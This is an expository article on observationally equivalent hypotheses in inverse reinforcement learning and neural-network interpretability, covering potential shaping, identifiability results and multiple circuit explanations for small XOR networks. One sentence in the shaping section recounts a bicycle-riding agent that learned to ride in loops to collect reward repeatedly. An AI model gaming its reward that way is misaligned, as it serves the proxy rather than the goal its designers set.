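# Choosing among observationally equivalent reward functions, circuits and explanations

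## What it means for two hypotheses to fit the same evidence

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they predict exactly the same evidence of a stated kind. The idea has a long history in statistics, economics and philosophy of science, and it now matters in artificial intelligence, where people want to know why a system behaves as it does. People who try to infer an agent's goal from its actions usually find several goals that would have produced them. People who study the inside of a neural network often find several parts that could do the same job and several algorithms that match the same internal activity. Such hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, so any choice between them has to rest on something else.

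### The left door

Suppose an agent in a corridor must go through either a door on its left or a door on its right, and it has gone left in every observed trial. It may like the left room. It may dislike the right room and be indifferent to the left one. Or it may have a habit of turning left and no preference between the rooms. More trials in this corridor will not distinguish these hypotheses, because all three predict that the agent will keep going left.

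Starting the agent from the far end can separate the two hypotheses, because the habit then carries it into the other room, while a preference about rooms takes it back to the usual one. Edward Tolman's laboratory ran this kind of test on rats in a cross-shaped maze to separate learning a place from learning a turn, as *Place vs. Response Learning* recounts. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* describes another version, in which rats always started from the same arm during training and ran to food in another. On days 8 and 16 the experimenters started them from the opposite arm. A rat that made its usual turn had learned a response, and a rat that ran to the usual arm had learned a place. The control animals shifted towards the fixed turn as training went on. This shift could not be seen on the ordinary runs, because both strategies produce the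 same path there.

Starting the agent from the far end still doesn't distinguish liking the left room from disliking the right room. Say that liking the left room means scores of 1 for left and 0 for right, and that disliking the right room means 0 for left and −1 for right. Left scores one point more than right in both cases, so an agent that must pick a door picks the left one. If the agent can also stay in the corridor for a score of 0, one that likes the left room still goes there, but one that only dislikes the right room has no reason to move.

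An equivalence class is the set of all hypotheses that the stated evidence cannot distinguish. If every trial starts from the near end, the class includes the liking, the dislike and the habit. Adding trials from the far end rules out the habit, and adding the option of staying put distinguishes the liking from the dislike. A quantity is identifiable when the evidence and the assumptions together determine it uniquely, or uniquely up to differences that everyone has agreed to treat as harmless. The same evidence can make some quantities identifiable and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total shows that the number of apples is even and rules out six oranges, but it doesn't determine how many oranges the shopper bought.

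Saying that two hypotheses fit the same evidence means little until someone specifies what the evidence is. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Position* with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetic. A magnet will distinguish them, but looking at them, weighing them or picking them up will not.

Members of an equivalence class can differ in ways that matter a great deal or not at all. Renaming the rooms changes nothing, and neither does counting the agent's score in tenths of a point, provided the agent always takes the best option. The difference between a habit and a preference matters more, because it changes what the agent does in untested conditions. Other differences are purely internal. One agent might compare the two rooms afresh each time, while another looks up its move in a table listing the best action for every possible building. Because they behave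 alike in every building, no behavioural experiment could tell them apart, but examining their internal workings might.

### Policies and rewards

Researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount rate. A transition is one step, written (s, a, s′): the agent is in state s, takes action a and arrives in s′. The reward function R gives each transition a number. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that the total for a whole run is

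G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward on the third step counts for 81% of its undiscounted value. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy takes only actions that maximise the expected total. The corridor agent's policy is to go left with probability 1.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a policy, using a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent gets from its reward to its actions. This assumption affects which differences between reward functions change the agent's behaviour. If the agent always takes the best action, it behaves the same way whether it prefers the left-hand room by one point or by ten. Another standard model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and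 β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. With β equal to 1, an agent with a one-point preference chooses the right-hand room about 27 times in 100, and an agent with a ten-point preference does so about once in 22,000. The scale of the reward can therefore be inferred from the policy if β is known. If β is unknown, the scale can't be inferred, because only the product of β and the scale affects the behaviour.

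Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, put the general point in a compact form. They treat a source of evidence as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent for that source when f(R₁) = f(R₂), and this relation divides all reward functions into classes. An intended use of the reward is a function too. Call it g; it might return the best policy for a particular building. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for that use exactly when

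f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In the corridor, let f return the agent's choice between two doors. The condition holds if g returns the same choice, but fails if g returns the agent's choice when it can also stay put. An agent that likes the left room and one that dislikes the right room choose the same door, but they choose differently when staying put is allowed. Cleverer analysis of the same data can't resolve the ambiguity, because hypotheses that predict the same data also predict the same result for anything computed from it.

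Some changes to a reward are safe in every environment. For example, potential shaping, which adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the current one, never changes which policies are optimal. Other changes are safe only in the environment where the observations were made. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under the standard behavioural models the ambiguity is harmless if the inferred reward is used only in the environment where it was learned. They also show that the reward is not guaranteed to transfer safely to a new environment.

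### Circuits and patching

A neural network computes in layers, and its activations are the numbers those layers produce on a given input. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the main components are attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which work on one position at a time. Each component reads from a shared running sum and adds its output to it. The whole computation forms a graph whose nodes are the components and whose edges show which components read each other's output. A circuit is a subgraph that someone claims carries out a particular task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use the word for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial part of the full model's performance on the task, and they point out that what counts as a circuit therefore depends on the method that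 found it.

Researchers test such claims by interfering with the computation. In an ablation, they replace a component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, and see what changes. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites the output of one MLP layer with the saved values, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for each layer shows where the model handles the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead show where the model detects the language.

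The direction of the patch also matters, because two careful experimenters who patch the same network in opposite directions can find different components. Suppose that component C gives the right output only when A and B both do. Spoiling either A or B in a good run breaks the behaviour, so an experimenter who works in this direction finds both. Restoring only one of them in a bad run achieves nothing, because the other is still wrong, so an experimenter who works only in this direction misses both. If C needs just one of A and B, the results reverse.

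A circuit can therefore match a network on one body of evidence and fail badly on another. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested circuits for a task in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, continues sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is Mary. Researchers had worked out the best-known circuit for this task by hand. With everything outside it replaced by averages, this circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The test allowed just two names as answers, so the circuit gave the correct name on most of the model's mistakes. Circuits from three automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors. All these circuits are nearly equivalent to the model on its successes, and anyone who checked only an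 average score would have missed the difference on its errors.

### Underdetermination, and whether the rivals are real

Philosophers of science call the general problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two forms, holist and contrastive. In the holist form, a failed prediction shows that something in a group of assumptions is wrong, but not which one. The physicist Pierre Duhem observed that this happens because nobody tests a hypothesis alone, and W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge. The problem arises in IRL whenever a bad prediction could be due to either the inferred reward or the behavioural model. In the contrastive form, the same evidence supports more than one theory. The tie may last only until better data arrive, or it may be permanent. Bas van Fraassen's example of a permanent tie is Newton's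 mechanics, which makes identical predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant velocity. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied that theories can be judged equivalent only relative to a particular state of science, since new instruments and new background assumptions can break the tie. They added that one of two theories with the same consequences may still have better support, for instance because it follows from a broader theory that has evidence of its own.

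Laudan and Leplin's reply is somewhat convincing for neural networks, because activation patching is a new instrument of that kind. It is much less convincing to reply, as many philosophers do, that there is no reason to doubt a good theory until someone produces a rival that fits as well. Such rivals are easy to produce for reward functions, as the corridor shows, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) enumerates them for small networks.

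Two theories with identical predictions may not be rivals at all. The natural response to van Fraassen's drifting universe is to stop making claims about absolute velocity, which leaves nothing to disagree about. Classical mechanics is a harder case. The Lagrangian formulation describes a system by its positions and velocities, the Hamiltonian by its positions and momenta, and physicists generally regard them as one theory in two notations. Curiel (2011), in *Classical Mechanics is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, disagrees, arguing that their underlying geometrical structures do not match and that the Lagrangian framework is more natural. North (2019), in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, also argues that the differences may be large enough to make them distinct theories but, according to Hunt, Carcassi and Aidala, favours the Hamiltonian version because it needs less mathematical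 structure.

Barrett, in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, traces much of the disagreement over whether Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are equivalent to the standard of equivalence used. Requiring every model of one theory to have a structurally identical model in the other is too strict, since it would split general relativity into two theories based on which sign convention a textbook adopts. Barrett prefers a standard on which the models of each theory can be translated into models of the other and back, preserving the relations between models and their empirical content. By that standard, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics can be equivalent or inequivalent, depending on exactly what one takes each theory to include.

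Explanations of networks also need such a standard. For Méloux and colleagues, two explanations conflict when they address the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, yet name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A description of individual neurons and a description of the overall strategy can therefore both be right, but two accounts that assign the same step to different neurons conflict. Anyone with access to the network's weights can ablate those neurons and see what happens, which makes this case different from the mechanics one, where nobody can open a pendulum to see whether it stores a velocity or a momentum.

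### Useful or true

Deciding which hypothesis to use is different from deciding which is true of the system. Skalse and Abate make this distinction for IRL. An engineer who wants a machine to imitate a demonstrator needs a reward function that makes the imitation work, and it hardly matters whether the demonstrator had that reward in mind. Someone who wants to understand the demonstrator needs the reward that the demonstrator pursues. Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction in interpretability research, between instrumental adequacy and ontological faithfulness. In one of their examples, a simple classifier can read parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, with more than 97% accuracy. But when researchers erased the information that such classifiers rely on, the model predicted words almost as well as before. So the model may make little use of the information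 that the classifier reads.

It is defensible to care only about whether a hypothesis is useful. Van Fraassen held that science should aim at theories that are right about everything observable, and that accepting a theory does not require believing its claims about what can't be observed. Any of the three hypotheses about the agent is good enough to predict its next trip down the corridor. Predicting what it will do in a new building requires finding out whether it is following a preference or a habit. Finding out what the agent is really after is harder still, even setting aside the dispute over what it would mean for a machine to have a goal. A hypothesis about its preferences could predict every move in every building and still be false, because a large enough table of habits would produce the same moves.

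## Different reward functions behind the same behaviour

An observer with unlimited time to watch an agent in every state could learn its policy exactly by counting how often it took each action. They still couldn't work out its reward function, because many reward functions lead to the same policy. Inverse reinforcement learning is therefore ill-posed even with unlimited data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer could infer a controller's cost function from its optimal policy, and that in the 1970s economists asked similar questions about people's preferences.

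### Rewards that fit any behaviour

The simplest reward that fits any behaviour is a constant. Suppose an agent gets one point at every step, whatever it does, and the discount rate γ is 0.9. Its discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 on every path, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. Ng and Russell (2000), who formally introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for all their algorithms.

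Excluding constant rewards doesn't narrow the choice much. A reward that gives one point for the observed action in each state and zero for any other also makes the observed policy optimal, since the policy collects the maximum at every step. This reward only restates the policy as a list of scores, and one exists for any agent that always takes the same action in the same state. Many less contrived rewards fit too. In the corridor with two doors, an agent that goes left fits any pair of scores in which the left room scores at least as much as the right, which is half of all possible pairs.

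Ng and Russell derived the corresponding conditions for any finite environment in which the reward depends only on the state. Each condition is a linear inequality requiring the observed action to lead to at least as much long-run value as each alternative, so the sum of two rewards that fit also fits. To choose among the rewards that fit, they suggested favouring one under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the largest margin. This rule discards the constant reward, but they offered it as a heuristic, and the agent's behaviour provides no evidence for it.

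### Potential shaping

Potential shaping turns any reward that fits into an unlimited number of others. Take a reward function R and assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, chosen freely. Then define

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first term goes to zero as n grows. The return of every run from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so their ranking stays the same.

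For example, suppose that γ is 0.9 and that an agent can walk to an exit either directly or through a hall. Let the potentials be 2 at the start, 10 in the hall and 0 at the exit. Entering the hall adds 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 to the reward. Moving from the hall to the exit adds −10, which is discounted to −9 because it comes one step later. Both routes therefore change the total by −2. The exit's potential must be zero because the run ends there, so no later step could cancel a nonzero value.

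Shaping also lowers the long-run value Q(s, a) of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between the actions' values don't change. A Boltzmann-rational agent's choices depend only on those differences, so shaping doesn't change its behaviour, just as it doesn't change a perfect optimiser's.

Engineers use shaping to speed up training by rewarding an agent for progress, so that it doesn't have to find the goal by chance. A badly chosen bonus can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. A bonus based on potentials prevents this, because the agent loses as much by moving away from the goal as it gained by moving closer. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that such bonuses always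 preserve the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve it is multiplying the reward by a positive number. According to *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already established the first of these results in 1975.

The same guarantee is a problem for IRL, because an observer can't tell from behaviour whether an agent's reward includes shaping terms, which could be of any size.

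### Agents that sometimes choose the worse action

Many IRL methods assume that the agent is entropy-regularised, which means that it gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The bonus in each state is λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). This is zero if the agent always takes the same action and greatest if it takes all of them equally often. The best policy for such an agent is

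π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ).

Here V(s) is the largest total of rewards and bonuses the agent can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) is the same total if it begins with action a. The formula resembles Boltzmann rationality with β = 1/λ, except that Q now includes future bonuses.

An agent of this kind chooses evenly among its actions when the reward is constant, so a constant reward can't explain why such an agent turns left four times in five. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) argue that the textbook example of the constant reward has given the false impression that rewards are never identifiable.

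A good deal of ambiguity remains all the same, and Cao and colleagues determined exactly how much. Let f(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and let T(s′|s, a) be the probability of arriving in s′. By definition, Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′). Put this into the formula for the policy, take logarithms, write v for the value function and rearrange:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s).

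The observer knows π and T but not v. Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any function of the state. For each v, exactly one reward function yields π with v as its value function.

The rearrangement shows that there is at most one such reward. The rest of the proof shows that an agent with reward f values the states at v. Let g(s) be the gap between the agent's true value for state s and v(s), divided by λ. Substituting f into the value equation shows that exp g(s) is an average, over the agent's actions, of exp(γ × the expected g at the next state). In the state where g is largest, that average can't exceed exp(γ max g), so max g ≤ γ max g. Since γ is less than 1, max g can't be positive. The same argument in the state where g is smallest shows that min g can't be negative, so g is zero everywhere.

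With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The class therefore has n free parameters, the values v(s), one for each state. In a grid with 100 squares and four moves, the reward has 400 numbers, the policy supplies 300 constraints, and 100 parameters stay free. One of these is harmless, because raising v by the same amount everywhere adds a constant to the reward, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. The others reflect a real gap in the evidence, because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the policy depends only on the sum of the two.

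### A two-state example

Suppose there are two places, A and B, and at each step an agent can stay or move to the other place. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. The observer finds that the agent moves with probability 0.8 when in A and stays with probability 0.8 when in B.

Setting v to zero in both places removes the last two terms of the formula and leaves f = log π. Moving from A and staying in B then each have a reward of log 0.8 = −0.22, and the other two actions each have a reward of log 0.2 = −1.61. If v is instead 0 in A and 2 in B, the reward for moving from A becomes −0.22 − 0.5 × 2 + 0 = −1.22. The reward for staying in B becomes −0.22 − 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 0.78, and the reward for moving from B becomes −1.61 − 0 + 2 = 0.39. The reward for staying in A is still −1.61. The table adds a third choice of v, which gives the two actions in each place equal rewards.

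| v(A), v(B) | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B | Chance of "move" in A if it leads back to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0.80 |
| 0, 2 | −1.61 | −1.22 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 0, 2.77 | −1.61 | −1.61 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.50 |

All three rewards produce the observed policy, but they describe very different agents. In the first row, the agent is rewarded for moving when it is in A and staying when it is in B, and gains nothing from being in one place rather than the other. In the third row, it is rewarded only for where it is, and it goes to B because the reward there is higher. The second row combines the two kinds of reward. The first and third rows express the corridor agent's habit and preference as reward functions.

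The last column shows what happens if someone rewires the environment so that "move" in A leads back to A. Both actions in A now have the same future, so only their immediate rewards matter. In the first row, the reward for "move" is 1.39 points higher, and the agent still chooses it with probability 0.80. In the second row, the difference is only 0.39 points, and the probability falls to about 0.60. It drops below 0.03 if v(B) is 10 and rises above 0.99 if v(B) is −10. The original observations, however many there are, are compatible with any probability strictly between 0 and 1. The two rewards also give different predictions for B, even though nothing there was changed. The first still predicts that the agent will stay in B with probability 0.80, but the second now predicts 0.88, because the agent can no longer leave A.

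The guarantee that shaping is safe in every environment doesn't apply here, even though the three rewards differ only by shaping (with Φ = −v), because f has no entry for the destination. The shaping term for moving from A was calculated for arrival in B, and it stays in the score when the move leads somewhere else. If the reward were a function of the whole transition, one could recompute the term for arrival in A. It would be v(A) − 0.5 × v(A) = 0, and the first two rewards would both predict 0.80. But an observer who has only the inferred scores doesn't know which part of them is shaping.

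Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, which Cao and colleagues cite. People's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so a pattern found under one policy may not hold under another. Cao and colleagues also note that many IRL methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as myopic. Maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used family, in effect sets the value function to a constant. For the agent above, that assumption gives the first row and its prediction of 0.80.

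One could instead require rewards to depend only on the state, which in this example picks out the third row, up to a constant. This assumption is partly testable, because some policies have no state-only reward that fits. If the agent stayed in B with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, its behaviour in A would require B to be worth 2.77 more than A, but its behaviour in B would require a difference of 0.81. Even when a state-only reward fits, it may not be unique. If the environment forces the agent to alternate between two groups of states, adding one point in every state of the first group and subtracting 1/γ points in every state of the second does not affect its choices, because after discounting, each subtraction cancels the addition before it.

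A deadline can make the rewards distinguishable. On the last step before a run ends, if nothing further is at stake, the agent's choice depends only on the immediate reward. Under the three rewards, the agent would then choose "move" in A with probabilities of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, so no rewiring is needed to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues extend a result by Kim and colleagues to prove that the agent's behaviour determines the reward up to a constant when the deadline and final payoff are known, provided that the reward doesn't change over time and that different sequences of actions make the agent divide its time among the states in sufficiently varied ways. If the reward may change from step to step, v can again be chosen freely. Watching the same agent under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, can also remove this freedom.

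### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Besides giving demonstrations, people can provide evidence about a reward by picking the better of two runs or by scoring whole runs. Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to the reward leave each kind of evidence unchanged. Apart from shaping, two kinds of change matter most.

The first, called S′-redistribution, moves reward among an action's possible next states while keeping the average the same. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 can become 5 and 5. S′-redistribution also includes any change to the reward for a transition that can't happen.

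The second is the optimality-preserving transformation, which is much broader. It allows any new values for the states, as long as the rewards are set so that the optimal actions achieve exactly those values and every other action achieves less. Shaping, redistribution and multiplying the reward by a positive number are all special cases.

| Evidence from one environment | Changes to the reward that it can't detect |
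|---|---|
| Exact long-run value of every action | Redistribution |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised agent | Redistribution and shaping |
| Policy of an optimal agent that uses all its best actions | Any optimality-preserving transformation |
| Total reward of each complete run | Shaping with zero potential in the starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions |
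| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments of runs | Rewards for impossible transitions; positive scaling; in some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and preserves the order of the rewards |

As in the corridor, an agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than a perfect one. In the grid with 100 squares, the policy of an entropy-regularised agent determines the reward up to 100 free parameters. If a perfect agent has a single best action in each square, all 400 reward values can vary, subject only to the inequalities that keep those actions best.

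Comparisons work the same way. A noisy judge picks the better run more often when the gap in reward is larger, so the percentages measure the gap, whereas a judge who never errs picks the better run every time, however small the gap. Noisy choices are more informative only if the noise has exactly the assumed form and the judge sees each pair many times. Real judges may not meet these conditions, and Skalse and colleagues list such errors in the model as a limitation.

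Fragments are more informative than complete runs because of how the shaping terms cancel. Shaping changes a fragment's total by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which depends on where the fragment ends, so comparing fragments with different endpoints reveals the potentials. Shaping changes a complete run's total by only −Φ(s₀). If all starting states have the same potential, this change is the same for every run, and comparing complete runs cannot detect the shaping.

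The uses of a reward can be classified in the same way. If the reward is used to compute an optimal policy for the environment that supplied the data, any transformation that preserves which policies are optimal is harmless, so most of the evidence in the table is good enough for that purpose. Noiseless comparisons of fragments are an exception, because they show which fragment is better but not by how much. Suppose each run lasts one step and the possible rewards are 1, 3 and 10. The judge would give the same ranking if the top reward were 4. But an agent choosing between a certain 3 and an even chance of 1 or 10 should gamble, because the gamble averages 5.5. With a top reward of 4, the gamble would average only 2.5, and the agent should take the certain 3.

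Ambiguity therefore does harm only when the intended use depends on differences between rewards that the data don't reveal. For instance, watching a perfect agent is enough to imitate it, but not to predict how often a less careful agent with the same reward would make mistakes. Combining data sources can help if they miss different distinctions. Exact action values reveal shaping but not redistribution, while the total rewards of complete runs reveal redistribution but not all shaping, so having both leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

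Using the reward in a new environment almost always requires distinguishing between reward functions that the data cannot tell apart. Suppose we assign arbitrary expected rewards to the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that some reward function has exactly those expected rewards in the new environment and the same long-run action values as the true one in the old environment. Evidence that can be computed from the action values, including all the standard kinds of policy, therefore cannot rule that function out. The theorem relies on rewards that depend on the destination. In the two-state example, such a reward could take any value for moving from A and arriving in A, because that never happens in the original environment. If reward depends only on state and action, redistribution is impossible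 and there is less ambiguity, but the example shows that what remains can still be enough to make a prediction wrong.

### Agents that discount differently

All these results assume exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) extend the analysis to agents that discount this way, whose preferences can reverse as time passes.

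In their gym example, buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the plan to buy a membership and exercise is at first worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once the agent has its membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A resolute agent sticks to the plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never buys the membership. All three behave the same way under exponential discounting, the only kind that never causes such reversals.

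An observer who sees someone walk past the gym therefore can't tell a sophisticated agent who values exercise from an agent who doesn't, unless they already know how the agent plans. Even then, the reward remains ambiguous. For noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate prove that the policy determines the reward up to a generalised form of shaping, which again lowers the value of all the actions in a state by an arbitrary amount. The result holds in environments where every run ends within a fixed number of steps. The new reward has no simple formula, and one has to compute it backwards from the end of the run.

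The ambiguity is harmful if the reward is then used with a different form of discounting. The walk to the exit shows that this can happen even when both agents discount exponentially. The shaping terms for γ = 0.9 cancel because the penalty for leaving the hall counts as 9. For an agent with γ = 0.5, the same penalty counts as only 5, so the detour gains 7 − 5 = 2 while the direct route still loses 2. The shaped reward, which was indistinguishable from the original at γ = 0.9, now favours the detour by 4 points more than the original does.

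Skalse and Abate prove a general version. Suppose the observed agent and the intended use give different weights to a reward one step away. Then, in any environment of this kind where the agent's choices affect which state comes next, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same observed behaviour but a different policy in the intended use. A reward inferred from people's impatient behaviour is therefore too ambiguous to determine what they would do with more consistent preferences, even if the observer knows exactly how they discount.

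### Continuous states and limited families of rewards

Counting one free parameter per state assumes finitely many states, but a robot's joint angles vary continuously. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the characterisation to general state and action spaces, for entropy-regularised agents with a fixed deadline and rewards that may change over time. They prove that two rewards produce the same distribution of runs exactly when they differ by shaping, apart from differences at states and actions that the agent visits with probability zero. The free choice is now a function on the state space for each time step, which no finite list of numbers can describe when the states are continuous.

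In practice, researchers often avoid this by restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and distance from an obstacle. The policy then determines all the weights unless some combination of the features amounts to shaping along the agent's runs. Changing the weights in the direction of such a combination doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the function their method minimises is flat in exactly these directions, and that the directions don't depend on the true weights. They also prove that the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But their measure of error excludes the flat directions, and more demonstrations don't reduce the error there.

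## Different circuits that perform the same task

Someone who studies a neural network can read every weight, record every activation, and rerun the network with any part of it changed, whereas someone who infers a reward from behaviour can't see how the agent arrives at its choices. Even with this extra evidence, Méloux and colleagues found more than one explanation for nearly all the networks they tested, which were small enough for them to list the candidate explanations.

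### Two ways to explain a network

Méloux and colleagues studied explanations that consist of an algorithm and a place in the network for each of its steps. In the strategy they call where-then-what, researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its neurons compute. In what-then-where, researchers first propose an algorithm and then search the network for activations that behave like the algorithm's variables.

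Researchers who start with the circuit apply two tests. The first is circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit, run on its own, gives a different output from the full network. A perfect circuit has an error of zero. The researcher then interprets the circuit by assigning each neuron a variable in an algorithm and deciding which activations count as which value, such as counting anything above 0.3 as a 1. The second test is whether this interpretation is a consistent mapping, which means that the value assigned to a neuron's activation always matches the value the algorithm computes from the neurons that feed it. For example, if a neuron labelled AND is fed by neurons with values 1 and 0, its activation must fall in the range labelled 0.

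Researchers who start with the algorithm use interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). For example, XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for it computes A OR B, computes NOT (A AND B), and outputs 1 if both results are 1. To test whether a certain neuron holds A OR B, researchers run the network on 00 and on 01. In the algorithm's run on 00, they change A OR B from 0 to 1, its value on 01. NOT (A AND B) is still 1, so the output changes from 0 to 1. In the network, they copy the neuron's activation from the 01 run into the 00 run and check whether the output also changes to 1. XOR's four possible inputs form 16 ordered pairs, and the neuron's IIA is the share of pairs for which the algorithm and the network give the same output after the replacement. A mapping from the algorithm's variables to parts of the network is perfect if every variable has an IIA of 1.

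### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR. They tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 perfect ones. For each neuron in these circuits, they listed every logic gate consistent with its activations. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from algorithms and looked for places in the network that fitted them. They tried only two algorithms, but each fitted in several places, giving 159 perfect mappings even after they excluded any contained in a larger perfect mapping.

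A second XOR network shows where such numbers come from. It has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations between them, and Méloux and colleagues print all 24 interpretations of one circuit. One of that circuit's first-layer neurons is most active when both inputs are 0, least active when both are 1, and in between when they differ. If the boundary between "0" and "1" is set at −0.003, only the activation for 11 falls below it, and the neuron computes NAND. At 0.321, only the activation for 00 lies above the boundary, and the same neuron computes NOR. The other first-layer neuron can also be read both ways. Since XOR has to separate the mixed inputs from both 00 and 11, one neuron must compute NAND and the other NOR, but either can take either role, and each arrangement accounts for half of the 24 interpretations.

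Many of the remaining differences are slight. Two interpretations, for example, differ on whether a second-layer neuron is an OR gate or a gate that copies its first input. These gates give different outputs only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input to the network can produce. If we compare only where the boundaries lie, the 24 interpretations reduce to six. Similarly, of 56 candidate algorithms, each a formula for XOR, four fit this network perfectly, but two of the four use the same neurons and differ only in whether a high activation counts as 1 or 0. The headline counts therefore overstate the number of rival explanations. Even so, the six remaining interpretations differ on what individual neurons compute, and either of two neurons can hold A OR B.

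Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with various logic gates and found that the counts grow quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

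Training on more tasks has the opposite effect. In a network with three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates it had to compute at once rose from one to four, and then showed no clear change. A network that performs more tasks presumably has less spare capacity for a second explanation. Language models are much wider than these networks but also perform far more tasks, and we can't tell from toy networks which of the two effects is stronger.

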